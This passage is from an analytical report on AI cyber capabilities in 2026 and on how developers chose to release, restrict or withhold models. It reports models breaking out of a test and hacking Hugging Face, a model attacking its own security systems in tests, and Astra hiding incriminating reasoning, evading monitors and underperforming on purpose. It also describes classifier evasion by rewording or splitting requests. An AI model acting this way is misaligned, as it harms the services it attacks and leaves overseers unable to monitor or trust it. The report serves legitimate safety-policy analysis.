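### Which kinds of work jumped

Irregular, a security company whose customers include AI developers, tested GPT-6 Astra on isolated tasks that covered separate parts of an attack. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, shows scores rising from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 94% to 100% in attacking networks. Scores for evading detection were almost identical, at 51% and 52%. Both models did so well on many of the isolated tasks that there was little room for improvement to show. Irregular still found a sharp increase in overall cyber ability, and judged that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets.

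In another set of tests, led by experts, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

Taken together, the tests support different conclusions about different kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Change in 2026 | Main reason for doubt |
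|---|---|---|
| Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code | Gradual; small open models could often do it by April | Many false alarms |
| Solving isolated security exercises | Gradual, at a fast pace | Scores are close to the maximum |
| Finding flaws in a large program | Probably a large gain, of unknown size | No matched comparison between old and new models |
| Building a working exploit | Clear jump with Mythos Preview | Old flaws may appear in training data |
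| Attacking a weakly defended network | Large gain with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | Only ten runs per model |
| Finding a route through a better-defended network | Clear jump with GPT-6 Astra | One network, with extra starting access |
| Evading detection | No visible change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Few tests |

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, although the model had a perfect record on Zero Energy. These results seem to conflict, but networks described as hardened can have different levels of protection. AISI's hardened network had strong security controls but lacked defenders, some standard protections and the latest updates.

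### Outside the simulation

Real networks can also be easier to enter than simulated ones. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Attackers can choose among thousands of companies, so they do not need a model that can defeat the best-protected one.

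For several months, recorded attacks did not clearly rise to match the jump seen in testing. In September, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

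The NCSC attributed this largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. It said that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that the tools let them do nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. But the attacks had become faster, larger in scale, more persistent and cheaper.

These attacks are therefore poor evidence that criminals have gained the abilities shown in ExploitBench or Zero Energy. Restrictions on the strongest models may have kept criminals from getting those abilities, or attackers may not have needed them while familiar weaknesses still worked. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed. AISI's ranges cannot show how likely that is, because they had no security team trying to detect the models.

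## The criteria for releasing, restricting or withholding a model

Developers have argued about when to hold back a language model since February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue almost any opening sentence in fluent prose. OpenAI at first published only the smallest of the model's four versions. It withheld the full version because of concerns over "malicious applications", according to the newsletter *OpenAI paces the frontier*. OpenAI was worried about fake news, spam and impersonation, but the debate that followed also shaped the rules developers now apply to hacking.

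### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. In the meantime it looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers on the risks. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported no strong evidence of misuse. But it also reported that extremism researchers had shown that extra training could make the model produce propaganda, and that OpenAI's detector missed about 5% of the full model's text.

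The delay was shorter than OpenAI had planned. In August, two computer science graduates published a replica of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing power. The lack of observed misuse doesn't show that the caution was unnecessary, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, and nobody could monitor what people did with downloaded copies.

### Attackers, defenders and marginal risk

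*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Many AI researchers had borrowed their view of publication from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often favours defence because maintainers can then fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that this reasoning doesn't automatically apply to AI. Publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders more if a good remedy exists and they can spread it quickly, as a software company can with a patch. No comparable remedy exists for the public's tendency to believe convincing fakes.

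By this test, a model that finds software flaws looks safer to share than GPT-2 did, as long as maintainers can fix the flaws before attackers use them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, nearly all of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides access to models into six levels rather than just open and closed. A model can be fully closed, released in stages, hosted on a website, available through a programming interface, downloadable, or fully open. More openness lets more people study and improve the model but gives the developer less control. Anthropic and OpenAI never considered publishing the weights of Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra, so they were choosing only among the more closed levels.

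In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Under their framework, an assessor names a specific threat, establishes the risk and the defences that exist without the model, and then looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk. The assessor also considers how easily society could defend itself, and states any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. They applied the framework to automated vulnerability detection and judged the marginal risk of the open models of the time to be low. The marginal risk would be higher for a model that builds exploits no other model can build.

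The marginal-risk test has a weakness when releases come often. Suppose each new model makes attackers 5% more effective than the best model already available. A reviewer could dismiss every one of these increases as negligible, but after ten releases attackers would be 63% more effective:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

A fixed baseline prevents this drift. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline when deciding which dangers to track, and Anthropic uses those of 2023 when measuring how much a model helps with biological weapons. But a fixed baseline leaves out newer tools that attackers can already download, so a developer that relies on it alone may restrict an ability that is freely available elsewhere.

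### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI began writing down their criteria in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Each company set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it said it would require stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High ability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open up unprecedented routes.

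In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model can be Critical in either of two ways:

- It can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", without human help, for "many hardened real-world critical systems".
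- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It runs the tests with the best available scaffold on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and it treats the results as a lower bound on what attackers might achieve. Experts can then investigate further. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, weighs the evidence and recommends a rating and safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

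Before OpenAI releases a High model, it needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework did not contain such a standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response to such a model.

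### Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's framework

Anthropic has moved away from making binding commitments in advance. In 2023 it committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still barred the company from deploying a model above a threshold without the required safeguards.

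Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow some of the stricter recommendations only if it is confident that its competitors are following them too.

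Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was in force when the company withheld Mythos Preview. The policy's four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, opportunities for AI systems to commit sabotage, and the automation of research. None covers hacking, so Anthropic had no rule for handling a model that could write exploits.

For the dangers the policy covers, Anthropic relies on automated tests, trials with experts and staff judgement. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how a new model changes the company's published risk assessment. Anthropic (2026) reports that since 29 April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its board, has been able to request outside reviews of these assessments. The trust must also approve the reviewers.

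The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, includes a cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it gives enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company also sets lower alert thresholds to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the cyber alert threshold but not the full one. If a model reaches the full threshold, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve the case before general release.

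Google DeepMind's wording is closest to what people care about, because it refers to harm rather than a list of things a model can do, but it is also the hardest to test. An evaluator can check whether a model has built a working exploit, while an estimate of expected harm also depends on who the attackers are, what they would do without the model and how quickly defenders respond.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

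In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low but decided not to make the model generally available. According to a footnote, this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

The two conclusions are compatible because the policy covers only the most extreme harms, such as threats to humanity's survival or the destabilisation of global systems. A wave of attacks on hospitals could be terrible without being catastrophic in this sense. (For legal compliance, Anthropic uses a much lower bar, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or damage of $1 billion.)

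Anthropic gave dual use as its main reason for restricting access to the model. Broad access might speed up attackers as well as defenders, so the company gave the model first to organisations that maintain important software. It also wrote that it would use what it learned to develop safeguards for later models that it did plan to release.

The decision was therefore mostly about timing. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a newer model with safeguards against misuse. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

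Mythos Preview shows that a company can be more cautious than its policy requires. Five days before the announcement, Anthropic had clarified that it remained free to pause development even if no rule required it. But outsiders cannot hold a company to voluntary caution. Anthropic could have cited the same policy and the same finding of low catastrophic risk to justify releasing Mythos Preview to everyone.

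### Why OpenAI slowed Astra and then released it

OpenAI's decision began with an accident during a test. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 some of the company's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model took part, but Astra did not. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. It was also not monitoring the unreleased model, because it had underestimated what that model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

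On 7 August, after a few days of testing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August. OpenAI had delayed releases before, but had never paused parts of development over safety.

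OpenAI gave the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results as reasons for the pause, and said that rapid progress in its research had made both more urgent. The incident showed that OpenAI's containment could fail, and the test results suggested that the next failure might be worse.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The evidence went beyond benchmarks made from known flaws. While solving tasks about recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Astra found two zero-days and used them in its attack. In the expert-led tests, it built a browser attack that ran commands on the computer itself when the browser opened a web page file. Its operating-system attack gave an ordinary user account full control.

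These results show that Astra could build serious exploits, but one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. Astra's failure against Irregular's fully hardened targets also counts against a Critical rating on the second criterion. OpenAI based the rating on all the evidence together and may have been stricter than a literal reading of the criteria required, which is safer than being too lenient.

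OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after its first warning. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and argued that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. On a set of prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, inspired by the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model a very hard task and the opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the runs, while Astra never did.

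Other results were less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. It sometimes evaded monitoring when testers told it to, and it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI stresses that this behavior mostly occurred when testers asked for it, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. A week after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

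### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI halted some of the work but continued smaller training runs and evaluations under stricter controls. A strict reader could call this a breach, because OpenAI had good reason from 7 August to think that Astra was Critical and had not published a standard for such models. In OpenAI's defence, it did not confirm the rating until September, and by then it had described the safeguards it considered necessary.

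In its September post, OpenAI names two dangers that the safeguards must address: malicious users and a model that takes harmful actions by itself. It does not specify how well the safeguards must work against either. OpenAI therefore decided what was sufficient after it knew what Astra could do and how well the safeguards worked. The advance commitment was still useful because it gave the company a reason to stop and the public a way to notice whether it did, but it did not establish when the company should start again.

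### Two similar dangers, two different decisions

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold in the company's rules | None | Reached "Critical" |
| Main danger named | Attackers using the model | Attackers using the model, and the model acting without permission |
| First users | Selected partners | The public, with advanced cyber work limited to testers |
| Main argument for the decision | Defenders should get access first | Safeguards make general release safe enough |
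| Time to general release | Nine weeks, in the form of a newer model | 27 days after the first warning |

Severity alone did not determine access. Astra was better at building exploits than Anthropic's model and carried OpenAI's highest rating, yet far more people could use it. The companies differed mainly in their safeguards. In April, Anthropic did not yet have safeguards it trusted for a general release, while in September OpenAI believed it had them.

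GPT-5.5 is a closer comparison, since it did about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. OpenAI rated it no higher than High in cybersecurity, as it did every model before Astra, and released it anyway. Mythos Preview did better on the hardest exploit tests, so Anthropic's extra caution was not necessarily inconsistent. Still, a model's abilities did not fully determine what its developer did with it.

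### Where the criteria conflict

The marginal-risk case for release was stronger for Astra than for Mythos Preview, because several strong models were already available by September. Astra therefore added less to what attackers could do than Mythos Preview would have added in April. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. The company must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI defended Astra's release by citing its safeguards, not this clause. If several companies adopted such a clause, each could stay slightly stricter than the least strict competitor while standards fell across the industry.

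A developer also has to estimate how soon others will match its model, and the same estimate can support either releasing or withholding it. If competitors are only weeks behind, withholding the model protects the public only for those weeks, but they may be defenders' only chance to fix flaws before attackers can find them. A developer that expects a long lead can wait for better safeguards, but waiting also denies ordinary defenders the model for longer. GPT-2's developers had about six months before someone replicated it. Anthropic had about two weeks before GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's ranges, though Anthropic's lead in building exploits lasted longer.

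Restrictions can hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found while responding to the attack. The company tried to use Anthropic's models, but they refused to help, so it turned to an open Chinese model, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. OpenAI expected Astra to refuse some legitimate requests too. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that without safeguards the same abilities would make attackers more effective, according to Fried (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Both concerns are reasonable, and a developer needs to know who is asking to resolve them, because measuring the model's hacking ability more precisely is not enough.

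A developer can withdraw access to a model after a limited release, which is a reason to try one, but doing so does not undo harm already done. An attacker keeps any exploits the model has written, and a competitor keeps the answers it has collected to train its own model. The developer should therefore consider how much damage users could do before it noticed, as well as whether it could shut the service down.

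Withholding a model from the public does not reduce the risks of using it internally. Before its staff started using Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first such review, to check whether the model would damage its systems. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model, meaning that it behaved as intended more reliably than earlier ones, but also thought that it probably posed the greatest risk from misbehaviour. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who makes fewer mistakes than a beginner but takes clients to more dangerous places.

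The Hugging Face incident made this concern concrete, since the unreleased model had no public users. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring when it trains or tests its most capable models with tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research, internal use and public release as separate stages with their own safeguards, which makes sense because a model can be safe enough for one stage and too dangerous for another.

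### General abilities and narrow thresholds

A threshold for one field works best if the dangerous ability is easy to separate from the model's other abilities. Hacking is hard to separate because so much of it is ordinary programming, so a developer could cross a cyber threshold while trying to build a better coding assistant. The same overlap makes it hard to target safeguards precisely. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt tasks that do not appear to involve security.

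Wording that seemed clear for weaker models can also become ambiguous for stronger ones. Under the policy in force in April, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons was whether a model could "significantly help" groups develop them. Anthropic admitted that Mythos Preview and many other models already met the literal wording, because they make scientists more productive in general. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold as intended, and in May it changed the wording. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts to cross the threshold.

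Anthropic's threshold for automated research changed too. In April, progress had to reach double the rate expected without significant AI help. By July, it also had to be double the fastest rate that Anthropic had sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The added condition is a sensible way to avoid mistaking a recovery from a slow period for an acceleration, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach. When a company rewrites a threshold soon after a model has come close to it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company is clarifying the safeguard or weakening it.

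OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend heavily on what "hardened" means. AISI and Irregular applied the word to different levels of protection, so an assessor could cite one set of tests to rate Astra Critical and the other to argue against that rating. The rating determines whether OpenAI must halt development, so the company would do better to specify which defences a hardened system has and how many such systems a model must defeat.

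A jump in hacking ability also affects risks outside cybersecurity. OpenAI notes that a model able to bypass sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other danger. A model that can find flaws in a developer's own systems could help someone steal the developer's model weights, including those of models with dangerous biological knowledge. After a large jump in hacking ability, a developer should reconsider its safeguards against other risks, even if the model's scores in those areas have not changed.

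Another approach is to start a review whenever a model is much more capable overall. Anthropic's policy requires a new discussion of risk for any released model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last full assessment. Such a rule can catch an ability that nobody thought to list, as happened with hacking in Anthropic's case. But it only requires the company to reconsider the risk, so a policy could also use thresholds to specify what the company must do next.

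### Commercial interests and computing power

Developers judge their own products, and the result affects their income. OpenAI sees sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini. This gives it a reason to release a model with strong cyber abilities, and perhaps also to offer the strongest version to selected organisations first. Restricting a model can also advertise it, as critics said of Mythos Preview, because calling a model "too dangerous to release" makes it sound impressive.

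A company without enough chips to serve everyone has to limit access to a model even if it considers the model safe. This may have been true of Mythos Preview. Anthropic charged five times as much per token for it as for its Opus models, which suggests that it was expensive to run. Anthropic did not give a shortage of computing power as a reason for limiting access. The release of Fable 5 in June does not show whether it was one, since Anthropic's safeguards and computing capacity could both have improved by then.

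OpenAI said that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which is some evidence that it took the danger seriously. But the Hugging Face incident had already embarrassed the company, so a visible pause also helped its reputation. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

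Outsiders can rarely determine a company's motives, but they can check whether it published a criterion before it knew the result and followed it when doing so was expensive. OpenAI did fairly well on this test with its Critical threshold, because it had published the wording more than a year earlier and slowed its own work when Astra came close. It did worse when it decided that the safeguards were good enough, because it had not published a standard in advance. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview, but it had made no verifiable promise about cyber abilities.

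## How access is restricted, and what it achieves

A restriction is useful if it keeps attackers away from a model while defenders use it to fix their software. In 2026 developers kept models inside the company, shared them with named partners, opened them to vetted users, released them with cyber requests blocked, or delayed their release. Anthropic has used all of these methods at some point.

### Inside the company

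If only a developer's own staff can use a model, outsiders can't misuse it without breaking in, but they can still benefit from it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and reported flaws to the maintainers. But a developer can't scan the private code of banks or cloud providers without their cooperation. Restricting access to staff also doesn't protect anyone from the model itself. For example, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face.

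### Named partners

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with Mythos Preview on 7 April. It gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, and in June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries. It looked for organisations whose code would cause catastrophic harm if compromised. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, which the first group had mostly lacked. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

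Limiting access to a list of partners keeps everyone else out only if every partner guards its access well. Suppose each partner has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an outsider in, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one outsider gets in during a year is 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. The 0.5% is invented, but any realistic figure would make the larger group riskier.

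A short list also leaves out most defenders. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, far more than it could select individually.

### Vetted users

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program takes applications instead. At first it gave approved security professionals fewer blocks on the Opus and Sonnet models. In October Anthropic merged it with Glasswing and added Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers:

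| Tier | Typical work | What Anthropic checks | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that flaws are real | Identity of the person or business, and a description of the work | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks and building exploits | The organisation's testing record or qualifications, and stricter security controls | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
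| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on power grids, flight systems or interbank transfers | Permission to test such systems, in a review with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals can apply only for the Defense tier. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

These checks are better at establishing who applicants are than what they intend to do. A criminal with a valid passport could describe plausible defensive work, and applicants vouch for their own security controls. Anthropic therefore also monitors approved users. It keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, but some customers are exempt, and the exemption makes them harder to investigate later. Limiting the number of users in the upper tiers also helps, because it leaves fewer accounts to steal.

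These precautions also burden honest users. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block approved users from doing permitted work. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs a separate approval for each service it sells.

Biology researchers can apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, since Mythos models could also help someone develop a biological weapon.

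OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels, Blue for defensive work and Red for simulated attacks. On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber and offered it first to a select group of Red customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). OpenAI trains its Cyber models to do security work better and to refuse less of it, and says that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious new flaws in Firefox and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. That is more than five times as many Linux exploits as a study using GPT-5.6 Sol produced in July.

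Google's Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber safeguards.

Developers can also share what a model produces without sharing the model. Since August, business customers have been able to use Claude Security to scan their code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Offering scans is a sensible way to reach more defenders, but a list of flaws is also dangerous. Anthropic intends the scans for code that customers own, but an attacker could try to submit a copy of someone else's program and claim to own it.

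### Public models with cyber requests blocked

Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic gives Mythos to vetted users and Fable to everyone else. Developers enforce the limits on public models partly with misuse classifiers, automated filters that run alongside the model and can block harmful requests or answers. Classifiers mostly have to filter requests without information about the sender, so they may block a hospital's security team as well as the gang attacking the hospital.

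Anthropic has chosen to block too much rather than too little. The safeguards on its public models stop most cyber work, and its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company is still trying to reduce false alarms about secure coding.

False alarms from safeguards do little harm in some fields. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The difference would probably be larger for programmers, whose ordinary work looks more like hacking.

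The public version of GPT-6 Astra shows what a false alarm can do to an agent. If OpenAI's safeguards flag an action in ChatGPT or in Codex, its coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. If a customer's own software is running Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops, Fried reported. Long tasks suffer most. With a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% per action, the chance of at least one interruption in 200 actions is

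1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

In 1,000 actions, it is 63%. As agents take on longer tasks, developers need more accurate classifiers just to keep interruptions as rare as they are now.

Attackers can also get past classifiers by rewording a request or splitting it into steps that look like ordinary debugging. In OpenAI's test of such tricks, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the disallowed cyber requests. If every new wording had that chance of working, eight attempts would give roughly even odds of at least one success. The developer can ban a user who keeps trying, so quick detection matters.

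As public models improve, more depends on these filters. Anyone can use Claude Opus 5.5, while Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users. Yet with its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. By this measure, someone who got past the public model's filters would have a better hacking tool than the restricted model. GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but that score is not comparable because each company's results come from different tasks.

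### The November delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's latest model. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for a more capable model, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It also limited its own employees' use of the model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic will also try waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train later ones.

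Delaying a release blocks attackers and defenders alike, so the developer cannot mistake one for the other. A delay works only if the developer uses the time to improve its safeguards and competitors do not release something similar in the meantime. Amodei hoped that the pause would push other companies to support a broader halt, but suggested that Anthropic would not hold back while they overtook it.

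Johnson reports no measurable standard the classifiers must meet. If Anthropic releases the model in January, outsiders will know that Anthropic was satisfied with the classifiers, but not how many attacks it expects them to miss.

### From possible flaws to patches

By 22 May, Anthropic and its first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

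Reuters did not report how many of these flaws the partners had fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software quietly, so outsiders cannot count the fixes.

Anthropic does publish a running count for its own scans of open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the numbers reported and patched in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures:

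| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,587, counting only those the model rated high or critical | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, reviewers had checked only 17% of the findings and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic gives reviewers the most serious findings first, so the rest may be less reliable. Confirmed findings are real bugs, but they include some that had already been reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The model also tends to overrate severity. In May, reviewers agreed with only 62% of its high or critical ratings.

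Backlogs form at two points. Security firms have to reproduce each flaw before they report it, and Anthropic says it has not yet had the capacity to report many confirmed flaws. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to write and test a fix, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic said in May that a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only the flaws that had been patched. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still have been unpatched more than five months later. Some of the unpatched ones may have been duplicates or too minor to fix quickly.

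Companies can fix flaws in their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used Opus 4.7, a weaker model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Glasswing's partners may therefore have fixed a much larger share of their flaws than the open-source projects did.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the open-source results "a staggering failure". VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, counted only 217 fixes. Cornelißen found that this figure included only the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger and left out hundreds of others that maintainers had patched.

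The roughly 1,650 duplicates don't support VulnCheck's further claim that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck is still right that patches have fallen far behind discoveries. Between the two dates in the table, reports to maintainers grew by nearly 3,500 and patches by only 532.

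In October, Anthropic tried to get around its shortage of reviewers with OSS Scanner, which sends the model's reports straight to maintainers who have signed up for them (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). In an early trial, professional testers checked 97 serious findings. They judged 85 good enough to report, found 11 real but already known or repeated, and rejected one (Pogorelec, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, 2026). Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation praised reports that include a working exploit because an engineer can verify them immediately.

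VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers were less impressed, deciding that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities and rating six as low severity, with nine still to assess. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the testers checked findings that the scanner rated serious, while curl's maintainers also know which uses of their program are realistic. OSS Scanner gets reports out faster, but it shifts the checking to maintainers, who were already short of time.

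### What a head start is worth

Anthropic wanted defenders to fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. How much they can fix depends on the length of the head start and the speed of patching. If maintainers patch a share r of the remaining flaws each month, the share patched after m months is

1 − (1 − r)ᵐ

The open-source count gives a rough value for r. Maintainers released 532 patches in the 5.4 months between 22 May and 2 November. The number of reported but unpatched flaws rose from 1,499 to 4,458 over the same period, for an average of about 2,980 if it rose steadily:

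532 / (2,980 × 5.4) ≈ 3.3% a month

This may be too low, because many reports probably arrived near the end. The following illustration therefore includes two faster rates:

| Head start | 3.3% patched a month | 10% a month | 30% a month |
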